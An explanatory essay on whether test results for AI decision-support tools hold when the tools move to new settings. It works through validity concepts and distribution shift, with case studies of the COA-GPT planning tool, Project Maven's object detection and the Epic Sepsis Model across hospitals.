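# Whether validation of AI decision-support tools carries over to new uses and settings

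## What it means to validate a decision-support tool

A decision-support tool is software that gives an analysis, prediction or recommendation to a person who formally makes the decision. Such a tool is usually tested before an organisation relies on it, and any test uses particular cases, users and tasks. The tool then often moves to another hospital, region or job, where people quote the old test result although it may no longer be true.

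A simple decision-support tool is a hospital alarm that reads a patient's pulse, temperature and blood tests, and warns a nurse when the estimated risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) passes a set level. The nurse decides whether to call a doctor. Another tool marks vehicles in satellite pictures, so that an image analyst can look at forty marked spots instead of a whole province. Large language models, which are trained on text and can be asked to do many tasks that nobody tested individually, can draft military plans. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes a planning tool of this sort from the US Army's research laboratory. An officer enters a mission, the terrain and a list of forces, and within seconds the tool returns several "courses of action" for the officer to amend or approve.

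NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests* (March 2026) describes a demonstration of software from the defence contractor Palantir that combines image analysis with planning. The system alerts an analyst to unusual activity in radar or satellite imagery. A chatbot suggests that the activity may be an armoured battalion, then proposes an airstrike, artillery or a ground team for a commander to approve. A mistake in identifying the vehicles could carry over into the plan.

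Verification checks that a decision-support tool matches its specification. For a hospital alarm, engineers might confirm that it reads laboratory results every five minutes and sounds when a patient's score passes 0.6. Validation means gathering evidence that the tool does what its users need in a stated use. The alarm, for example, needs to warn nurses about the right patients early enough to help them. A tool can pass verification and still fail validation, because its specification may be wrong for the ward.

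### Counting right and wrong answers

Most validation results are ratios of a few counts. Suppose a hospital runs the sepsis alarm on 1,000 patients and later establishes who had sepsis (the figures are invented):

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis that the tool flags (40 of 50, or 80%). Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis that it does not flag (855 of 950, or 90%). Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct (40 of 135, or about 30%). A tool with 90% specificity can still be wrong in about seven of every ten alarms because the base rate, the share of all patients who have sepsis, is only 5% here. Positive predictive value changes whenever the base rate changes, even if sensitivity and specificity stay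 the same.

All three measures need ground truth, the correct answer against which testers score the tool, and ground truth can be unreliable. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites an exercise in which seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia and all seven agreed on 52 of them.

Many tools produce a score or a probability, and the user chooses the threshold for acting on it. Two further measures apply to the scores themselves. The area under the curve, which clinical papers often call the c-statistic, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. Calibration is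 how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a tool is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 of the patients it gives a 20% risk will turn out to have sepsis.

A tool can keep a good area under the curve while its calibration worsens, because the area under the curve depends only on how the tool ranks patients, and halving every stated risk leaves the ranking unchanged. Van Calster and colleagues report that EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated risk across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start of the period, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% did. The area under the curve stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the problem.

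Accurate probabilities matter because people act on them. If doctors recommend a biopsy whenever the estimated risk of serious prostate cancer reaches 10%, a model that overstates risk will lead them to recommend unnecessary biopsies to many men.

### Three kinds of validity

The measures above describe how a tool performed in a test. Researchers ask three further questions about what conclusions the test justifies. *Measure*, part of the voluntary AI risk management playbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists all three.

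A test has construct validity if it measures what its developers claim it measures. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) give the example of an employer who uses a model to forecast how long applicants will stay in a job and reads a low forecast as a sign of poor diligence. The forecast may be accurate, but how long someone stays also depends on pay, working conditions and outside offers.

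Internal validity concerns whether a result came from what the testers think it came from. Van Calster and colleagues also discuss a model for spotting hip fractures on X-rays, which reached an area under the curve of 0.78 on its test images. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture patients matched on age, recent falls, pain and similar facts, the figure fell to 0.67. It fell to 0.52, close to chance, when they also matched on the scanner and the urgency of the order. Much of the original score seems to have come from the circumstances of the scan. The original test could not have revealed this, because randomly splitting one dataset puts the same clues in both the training and test images.

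External validity is the extent to which a result holds for people, places, times and tasks other than those studied. A program that finds vehicles well in desert images may not find them as well in forest images. The usual threat to external validity is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a tool was tested on and those it is used on.

Evidence on one of these questions does not answer the others. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that random assignment can show that access to an AI tool caused a difference, but that generalising to other populations, organisations or versions of the system takes further evidence. In medical statistics, "internal validation" means testing a model on the same patient population that supplied its training data, which is weaker than showing internal validity. The fracture model did respectably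 in internal validation, but its internal validity was poor.

### What a single test result covers

A percentage from a validation study describes how a tool performed a particular task on a particular date, given the cases, inputs, users and consequences of error in that study. Reporting the percentage alone can leave out much of this information. For example, the best version of the planning tool COA-GPT came within 3.4% of a human expert's average score, but Goecks and Waytowich tested it in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II.

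| Part of the claim | In the COA-GPT test | A change that could undo the result |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Write one set of orders at the start of a battle | Revising orders as the battle develops |
| Cases | One map, one list of forces, an enemy with fixed positions and patrols | Other ground, or an enemy who manoeuvres |
| Inputs | The type and position of every unit on both sides | Reports that are partial, late or false |
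| Users | Two standard feedback messages, the same for every plan | Staff officers writing their own, in a hurry |
| Consequences | Ten points for each enemy unit destroyed, minus ten for each friendly unit lost | Deaths, including those of civilians, who had no place in the score |
| Date and version | GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4-Vision, in early preview versions | Another language model inside the same software |

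Goecks and Waytowich ran 50 simulations for each version of the tool, but these were five plans run ten times each in a game they describe as mostly deterministic, so the evidence is closer to five cases than fifty. In the feedback messages, the user told the tool to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation and to split the ground forces towards the two enemy artillery units. Scores rose after this tactical advice from somebody who knew the map, so part of the result is due to the user. The tool also lost more friendly units than the other methods. The researchers suggest that this may be because it gave its orders once, while the human expert steered units throughout the game.

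The COA-GPT paper also says that the system adapts to new forces and new terrain without retraining. This is true in the sense that a language model will produce a plan for any map an officer describes. Whether those plans are any good has to be tested, and the paper leaves other terrain, other forces and a thinking opponent to future work. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University warns that this kind of flexibility in military tools, without well-defined uses or guardrails, can confuse operators and lead to misuse.

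By July 2026 the Army had taken COA-GPT to a large field experiment at Fort Irwin in California. According to DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, the tool now has a "plug-and-play" design that lets researchers swap its components without rebuilding the whole, so the name COA-GPT no longer identifies the specific combination of components that received the 2024 score.

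### Why no prediction model is simply "validated"

Van Calster and colleagues argue from this sort of dependence that nobody can definitively claim a clinical prediction model is "externally valid", and that researchers should drop the phrase. They give three reasons.

Patients vary, even between hospitals that admit people by the same criteria. Researchers tested one model for predicting death from COVID-19 on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. On average, about 65 patients died for every 100 deaths the model predicted, but in a new group of patients the researchers would expect anywhere from 23 to 189. A hospital adopting the model could not have known from the average whether it would greatly overstate the risk of death or understate it by nearly half.

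Measurements also vary, because scanners differ and so do the people who fill in the forms. In a study of ovarian tumours across 19 hospitals, the recorded share of patients on hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0 to 20% depending on the clinician, partly because clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. More careful measurement in the new setting can make a model's performance worse, since the model learned from rougher measurements.

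A validated tool can also become less accurate over time as patients get older, treatments improve and the risks change, as happened with EuroSCORE. A successful tool can even make its own predictions less accurate. If the alarm leads nurses to treat high-risk patients early, fewer of them fall ill, and the stated risks become too high.

Van Calster and colleagues reject treating validation as a status that a model acquires once and keeps. One might object that, by the same standard, no bridge or medicine is ever validated either. They partly concede the point. In their view, consistently good results across tens of varied locations would be an important and reassuring finding, though still no guarantee for the next location. They want testers to measure how much performance varies from place to place, and users to run a local study before adoption and keep checking afterwards. This advice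 seems right and is more useful than the slogan in the title. The COVID-19 range is bad news about one model, but a hospital can also use it to plan.

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* notes that researchers use "validation" inconsistently, and that readers can wrongly take "validated" as a sign of approval for clinical use. The definition also affects how many models count as validated. In *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models*, a review of seven models for an infection in dialysis patients, 14% of the models had undergone external validation under a strict definition and 43% under a more inclusive one. The review found none of them ready for routine use.

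The three reasons concern patients, measurements and dates, and mostly assume that the task and the users stay the same. Two papers from 2026 cover more of the combination. In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) argue that an organisation should describe the setting before it chooses any measure. The description should cover who uses the tool, at which point in the work, under what pressures, and how an output leads to an outcome. Their hypothetical example is a rail operator that uses software to rank job applicants. Recruiters short of time may come to trust whoever appears at the top of the list, and no accuracy score for the ranking would reveal this habit. Someone has to watch recruiters at work to see it. Operational tests follow the same reasoning, using typical users and equipment under conditions close to real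 use. Holmes and colleagues have not yet tried their method in real deployments.

Mukundan and colleagues treat validity as a property of the claim an institution acts on. They propose that a hospital or employer write a "Validity Case" stating the claim, the evidence for it, and the tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions that the evidence covers. The document would also state who can suspend use and which changes require a new validation, such as a new model, patient population or workflow. They argue that if doctors with an AI tool diagnose better than doctors without one, the trial supports the human-machine team, meaning the tool and its users judged by the decisions they produce together. It does not show that the tool would do well alone, because the doctors may have been catching its errors. The proposal is untested, and they acknowledge that its effectiveness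 still needs empirical study.

Applying every boundary on this list strictly would stop most tools from ever being used, because some part of the combination is always changing. A nurse resigns, a satellite gets a new camera, or a supplier updates a model. No hospital or army can repeat a full validation each time, and many of these changes will be harmless. Hospitals and armies therefore need to know which parts can change, and by how much, before the tool must be validated again.

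## How changes in terrain, sensors and base rates undo a test result

The answer depends on how the new setting differs from the test setting, and a little probability helps to separate the possibilities. Take a program that examines small squares of satellite imagery and reports whether each contains an enemy vehicle. Let x stand for the input (the picture) and y for the correct answer (vehicle or no vehicle). Testers draw their cases from a joint distribution, P(x, y), which describes how often each picture occurs together with each answer. It splits into factors in two ways:

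P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y given x)

P(x, y) = P(y) × P(x given y)

P(x) describes how often each sort of picture turns up, and P(y given x) is the chance that a particular picture shows an enemy vehicle. P(y) gives the base rate, and P(x given y) describes how squares with vehicles, and squares without them, look. Distribution shift can begin in any of three places:

| Change | What differs in the new setting | What stays the same | Example |
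|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs (covariate shift) | P(x) | P(y given x) | More pictures of snow, fewer of sand |
| Base rate (label shift) | P(y) | P(x given y) | Vehicles in one square in a hundred, where it used to be one in five |
| Relation between input and answer (concept shift) | P(y given x) | Often P(x) | A pickup truck that usually carried fighters in one province usually carries vegetables in the next |

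A move to a new setting tends to combine these changes. An army that goes from a desert war to a northern one may meet snow, emptier ground and unfamiliar lorries in the same week. Distinguishing the changes is still useful because testers can correct an old result for some of them without running a new test.

### A different mix of pictures

Suppose the program is right on 95% of desert pictures and 60% of snow pictures (invented figures). If 5% of the test pictures show snow, its overall accuracy is

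0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.9325,

or about 93%. In a new setting where 80% of the pictures show snow, its accuracy is

0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.67.

The program is exactly as good on each terrain as before. The 93% was an average across terrains, weighted by how many pictures of each the testers chose.

Anyone who knows the new mix can calculate the new average from the old test. Let c(x, y) be 1 when the program's answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. Accuracy in the new setting is the sum of P_new(x) × P(y given x) × c(x, y) over all pictures and answers. Multiplying and dividing each term by P_test(x) turns that sum into an average over the test cases:

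new accuracy = average over test cases of w(x) × c(x, y), where w(x) = P_new(x) / P_test(x)

In the example, each desert picture gets a weight of 0.20 / 0.95, or about 0.21, and each snow picture gets 0.80 / 0.05, or 16. The weighted average is again 67%.

Giving snow so much weight makes the estimate uncertain. In a test of 1,000 pictures, only 50 show snow, and the program gets 30 of those right. With so few cases, a rough 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on snow runs from 46% to 74%. Accuracy in the new setting could then be anywhere from about 56% to 78%, although the original 93% looked precise because it came from 1,000 pictures.

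The formula fails if the test included no snow pictures. P_test(x) is then zero for every snow picture, so calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero, and there would be no snow results to weight anyway. Statisticians call the missing condition positivity, which requires that every kind of case that occurs in the new setting had some chance of appearing in the test. The program would have scored 95% on an all-desert test. From that score, we could infer only that its accuracy in the new setting lies between 19%, if it gets every snow picture wrong, and 99%, if it gets every one right.

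Even when the test includes snow, the calculation assumes that the test snow resembles the snow where the tool will be used. Fifty pictures of a light dusting on open fields are weak evidence of how well the tool will perform on vehicles under fir trees in January. Testers can divide "snow" into finer groups, but each division leaves fewer pictures per group, and eventually some groups will have none.

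### When the thing sought becomes rarer

A change in base rate can ruin a tool's usefulness while leaving its accuracy almost untouched. Suppose the program has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and that both hold wherever it goes. The share of its alarms that are correct is

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b)),

where b is the base rate. For 10,000 squares of imagery:

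| Base rate | Squares with a vehicle | Vehicles flagged | False alarms | Positive predictive value | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,800 | 400 | 82% | 94% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | about 500 | 2% | 95% |

Between the top row and the middle one, the share of alarms that are correct falls from four in five to roughly one in seven. Accuracy rises by a point, because most squares are now empty and the program is slightly better at classifying empty squares. *Do You See What I See?* (2022), a paper on software that screens online images and video, notes that terrorist propaganda can be such a small share of what people post that a program labelling everything "not extreme" would be at least 99.9% accurate. The paper recommends reporting precision and recall, which are the machine-learning names for positive predictive value and sensitivity.

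But precision can't be interpreted without a stated base rate, and the base rate in a test is often artificial. Testers add vehicles because ten in 10,000 squares would be far too few to measure sensitivity. The resulting precision applies only where vehicles are that common. To keep its 82% precision at a base rate of 1%, the program would need a specificity of about 99.8%, or one false alarm in 500 empty squares instead of the current one in 20.

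Users can sometimes estimate the new base rate, b, from the alarm rate alone. If sensitivity is 90%, specificity is 95% and 5.85% of squares set off an alarm, then 0.90 × b + 0.05 × (1 − b) = 0.0585, which gives b = 1%. The estimate depends on sensitivity and specificity being unchanged in the new setting, which is often in doubt, and a small change can cause a large error when the base rate is low. If the true specificity were 94%, the alarm rate would be 6.84% and the same equation would give a base rate of 2.2%, more than double the real figure.

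Neither correction helps when the relation between input and answer changes. Suppose that 70% of pickup trucks of a certain type carried fighters during the test, but only 10% do in the new province. If a program flags every such truck, the share of its alarms that are correct falls from 70% to 10%. The pictures may look the same and the alarms may come at the same rate, so an operator who watches only those has no warning of the drop. Detecting it requires collecting new ground truth about who was in the trucks.

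### Why equal scores can hide different tools

The snow example rests on an unexplained assumption that a program would do worse on snow, though a person who has seen tanks only in the desert will usually recognise one in a snowy field. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) attribute many such failures to shortcuts, which they define as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions.

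Researchers showed how a change in test conditions can undo a good result by training a small network to tell stars from moons. Every star in the training pictures sat at the top right or bottom left, and every moon at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify them by position. At least three rules would have passed the original test: judging by shape, judging by position, and counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Testing on thousands more pictures with the same arrangement would not have revealed whether the network was using shape or position.

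Cows usually stand on grass, so an image-recognition network can do well at finding cows by finding grass, and then miss a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify which hospital system a scan came from, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate. They argue that collecting much more data does not by itself remove opportunities for such shortcuts, because large datasets have systematic biases too.

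A cow detector that relies on grass may be adequate for a farmer whose cows never leave the pasture. Grass does make a cow more likely, and people also recognise things faster in their usual surroundings. The problem arises when someone takes the test score as evidence that the tool recognises cows, and then uses it on a beach.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that tools built from the same data can take different shortcuts, so testers cannot count on finding the fault once. They call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data (cases from the same source that the developers kept back for testing) but behave differently elsewhere. The test score does not show which of these models the developers have, just as knowing that two numbers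 add up to ten does not show which two they are.

An invented case shows how this could affect the satellite program. Two training runs use the same pictures and the same code. The first happens to produce a model that relies on the outlines of vehicles, the second a model that relies on the tracks they leave in sand. Both are right on 95% of desert pictures, but on snow the first is right on 90% and the second on 50%. In a setting where 80% of the pictures show snow and the rest show desert, their accuracies are 91% and 59%. A buyer could not have told from the desert test which model to choose.

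D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed (a number that fixes the random steps in training), and checked that these choices did not affect the ordinary test score. They then gave the models stress tests, each designed to probe a particular weakness. They found evidence of underspecification in all four areas, as stress-test results varied between models. A fault built into the data would have lowered all the models' results.

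Models also fail because they learn shortcuts. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. This shortcut improves the test score because the ink records a doctor's judgment, so a model trained to score well will tend to learn it. With underspecification, a model that relies on the right features may score just as well, but the developers can't be sure they will get that model. D'Amour and colleagues connect this to a lack of positivity, the same gap that makes reweighting fail. If every vehicle in the training pictures has tracks behind it, nothing in the pictures distinguishes a rule for detecting vehicles from a rule for detecting tracks.

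This has an awkward consequence for anyone deciding which changes require a new validation. A supplier may retrain a tool on the same data with the same code, obtain the same score, and reasonably regard the result as the same product. Its behaviour on snow may nevertheless have changed. Repeating the original test will not reveal this, so the stress tests have to be repeated with each new version. D'Amour and colleagues describe three sorts that testers could use:

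- Score each subgroup separately, such as snow pictures and desert pictures.
- Score the tool on a deliberately altered collection, for example pictures from a different camera.
- Change one feature of a single picture, such as erasing the tracks behind a vehicle, and see whether the answer changes when it should not.

The last of these can reveal a dependence on tracks even if the testers have no pictures of snow. All three work only if someone has thought of the relevant weakness beforehand.

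### A new sensor and a steeper angle

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, featured in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* (2021), describes an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, said that the program performed well with data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. With this data, the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its stated confidence was 90%.

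An analyst who relied on that 90% confidence would have expected about ten errors in every hundred answers and received about seventy-five. Simpson found this overconfidence more worrying than the low accuracy. A program that became less confident on unfamiliar pictures would at least give its users a reason to look again. But a model learns its confidence from the same pictures as its answers, so its confidence is not guaranteed to fall when the pictures change. Both calibration and accuracy therefore have to be checked in the new setting.

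The test is more useful as a warning than as a measurement, because Simpson gave round figures in a talk and Defense One reports neither the number of images nor the program's score before the change. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles changed at once, so nobody can tell from the account how much each contributed. Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should stop pursuing such tools.

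The obvious remedy is more data, but it is harder to collect than in civilian work. Developers of driverless cars can film pedestrians from any angle. Armed forces may have plenty of overhead imagery but very little from other viewpoints, and they cannot arrange to photograph Russian or Chinese missile launchers from the missing angles. Some developers therefore train on artificial images made from real ones. Opponents may also deliberately change how their equipment looks, so the data goes out of date sooner.

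### Project Maven in jungle, snow and sea spray

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video and has since used its software in several climates. In *Project Maven* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson traces this history from Afghanistan to the Taiwan Strait. Kraus (2026), reviewing the book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, notes that it draws on hundreds of interviews and that the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. The figures below therefore come mostly from what insiders told Manson, and outsiders have no published test reports to check them against.

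The first algorithms went to Somalia in 2017 and performed badly even there. Kraus reports that more than half of their detections were wrong. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the algorithms also judged each frame of video separately, so the marks around objects flickered on and off. Tests on still images would not have revealed the flickering. Analysts found it distracting and soon stopped using the software.

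The software improved in dry terrain and was then used in the Philippines. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, gives success rates of 70% in Afghanistan and 30% in the Philippines. In an interview with The Wire China, Manson put the Philippine figure at "30 percent accuracy or lower" and gave two causes: the objects were different, and the background was largely green. Neither account defines success or dates the figures, although Manson places the Philippine episode before the software's use in Ukraine in 2022. Differences in how success was defined would be hard pressed to explain a drop of about 40 points on their own. Reweighting the desert results could not have predicted the drop, because they included no jungle pictures.

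When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the software had to process images of snow and a new kind of wreckage. Manson told The Wire China that it could not recognise tanks, or distinguish those whose turrets had blown off, which made it useless for assessing battle damage. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The Americans redirected satellites, collected pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and sent them to the companies that supplied the algorithms. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson (2026) describe calls to Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business for better algorithms, and retraining overnight. The scores began to rise, and by May, according to Kraus, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing the locations of possible targets to Ukraine.

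So the loss was at least partly reversible, given fresh pictures and suppliers willing to work through the night. None of these accounts includes the score after retraining. Such a score could also mislead, because tanks queuing on an open road are about as easy to see as tanks get. A model trained on pictures of them could pass a test on similar pictures and still miss tanks hidden in a wood.

*Point, click, destroy* reports that long after its introduction in Ukraine, Maven still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. If that rate held across 100 square kilometres containing 50 Russian vehicles, the software would make about 1,000 false detections. Even if it found all 50 vehicles, fewer than one detection in twenty would be correct. Over a crowded tank park, a much larger share would be correct, because each square kilometre would contain many more vehicles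 for the same number of false detections.

The best-known comparison with people comes from Bloomberg's 2024 reporting. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of that reporting, says that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in tests, against 84% for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. It adds that the training data emphasised deserts and that success rates dropped elsewhere. The 60% is therefore another average over a mix of terrain that the summary does not specify.

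Manson told The Wire China that Maven's developers objected to such comparisons, arguing that the software could scan far more ground than any team of people, leaving analysts to check what it found. This is a fair point about speed and coverage, but it does less to excuse the misses. An analyst who checks only the marked spots can discard false alarms but will not find the vehicles the software missed.

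More recent accuracy figures by terrain are lacking. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives none for recognition in snow, jungle or desert. It separates Maven's target recognition from the Maven Smart System, the wider software platform that displays the detections alongside many other kinds of data. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using the platform matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war, and that the platform has improved dramatically since then. But that comparison measures staff efficiency, which can be high even when the detections are wrong.

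Manson's account of the newest setting, the western Pacific, suggests that the problem persists. In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to collect pictures of Chinese vessels, and in the summer of 2025 it showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer, though only "sometimes", according to Bateman and Manson. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy in 2026 was still "not where anyone would want it to be", despite the enormous amount of data. Some of the algorithms run on small drone boats with a single camera, and sea spray on the lens can make the software lose a ship it was tracking. More pictures of destroyers may do little to fix that, but a boat with several lenses would be less vulnerable.

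## What hospitals found when tools were moved, and how tools are refitted

Hospitals can measure such losses far better than armed forces can, because they record what later happened to each patient. A hospital can count how many of a year's sepsis alerts were right, and other hospitals can repeat the count on their own patients.

### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis alarm called the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and each hospital picks the score that triggers an alert. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic built and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*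 (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic's documentation gives an area under the curve between 0.76 and 0.83 at three sites.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the alarm at the University of Michigan's hospital. They used 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and found an area under the curve of 0.63. With an alert at any score of 6 or more, their published figures give this table:

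| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The alarm missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and set off alerts for 18% of all patients. About 12% of those alerts were correct, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors gave timely antibiotics in all but 183 of the 843 cases the alarm caught, so an alert might have helped only those 183 patients.

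Epic objected, in a statement that Jercich quotes, that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before use. It added that the alarm would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. A higher threshold would have cut the false alerts, but it would have missed at least as many patients with sepsis and left the area under the curve unchanged, so the objection about the threshold is only a partial answer. Epic's point about the 183 patients is stronger, although staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts for each of them.

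The fall from at least 0.76 to 0.63 reflects both a change of hospital and a change in how sepsis was defined, and the published figures don't separate the two. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had counted every case billed as sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health authorities use and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis.

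Epic's definition also made it easy for the model to score well. The first version used antibiotic orders as an input. If a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics, the score could rise, and the hospital might later bill the stay as sepsis. The model would then be right about something the doctor already suspected, much as the skin-lesion network was right because of the surgeon's ink. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults, which found that the model could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before they received treatment.

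Accuracy also varied between hospitals in the same network. Across nine of them, with more than 800,000 encounters in total, the area under the curve ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. About 12% of patients had sepsis in the two hospitals where the area under the curve was lowest, compared with 4% to 5% in the two where it was highest. A likely reason is that very ill patients without sepsis resemble patients who have it, so the model has more trouble telling them apart in hospitals with many very ill patients.

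### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a rebuilt model that each hospital can adjust on its own past records, a process Epic calls localisation. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the rebuilt model, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed the second version through 227,091 encounters in four US health systems. Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.83 to 0.86. The researchers found 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version beat the old one at every site, where the old one managed between 0.65 and 0.84. To compare the sites fairly, they looked for the threshold at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases in each:

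| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Patients with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Using Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, while Michigan's threshold of 14 would have given Emory's staff many more false alerts. The model ranked patients better at MetroHealth than in Oregon, but a larger share of Oregon's alerts were correct because sepsis was about three times as common there.

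Wong, Currey and colleagues think the model works better for infections that patients already have on arrival than for those that develop during a long stay, which would explain its better results at Emory and MetroHealth. Because Epic advises against relying on a score in the first hour if the patient's blood count has not come back, they had to exclude some patients, including 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. A hospital with a slow laboratory could therefore install a model with good published results and get no usable warning for many of its patients.

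All four health systems had localised the model before switching it on, so the study can't show how the standard version would have performed. Some evidence comes from a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, which tested the standard version in three hospitals near Boston without showing staff its scores. Over 31,951 hospital stays, the model's area under the curve was 0.86, as good as Epic's own figure. The preprint also cites a 2025 study by Currey and Tarabichi of 35,076 emergency visits, in which the second version reached 0.90.

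But Tuttle and colleagues then scored the same alarm on the same patients in another way and got an area under the curve of 0.62. The usual method gives each patient one score. For patients with sepsis, it was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it was the highest in the whole stay. Half of the stays without sepsis lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. The alternative method takes the highest score from the previous two hours, every hour, and checks it against whether sepsis followed within the next eight. This is closer to what a nurse wants to know when an alert appears. By this method, about 4% of alerts were correct, or 24 false alerts for each true one. When the researchers simulated silencing the alarm for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals do, the area under the curve dropped to 0.53, because early false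 alerts blocked later correct ones.

The gap between 0.86 and 0.62 is larger than the drop that made the first version notorious, and it appeared even though the tool had not been moved. Wong, Currey and colleagues also scored individual predictions, using a 12-hour window, and got results between 0.75 and 0.85. An old score can be fairly compared with a new one only if both were calculated in the same way.

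### How often tools lose accuracy

The sepsis alarm is unusually well documented, but other tools have also done worse in new settings, as its first version did. In *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) reviewed 86 algorithms that read medical images and had been tested on both their original data and outside data. Performance fell on the outside data for 70 of them (81%). The drop was at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 algorithms, including 21 for which it was at least 0.10. AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* adds that 46.5% changed little in either direction and fewer than 5% improved by 0.05 or more.

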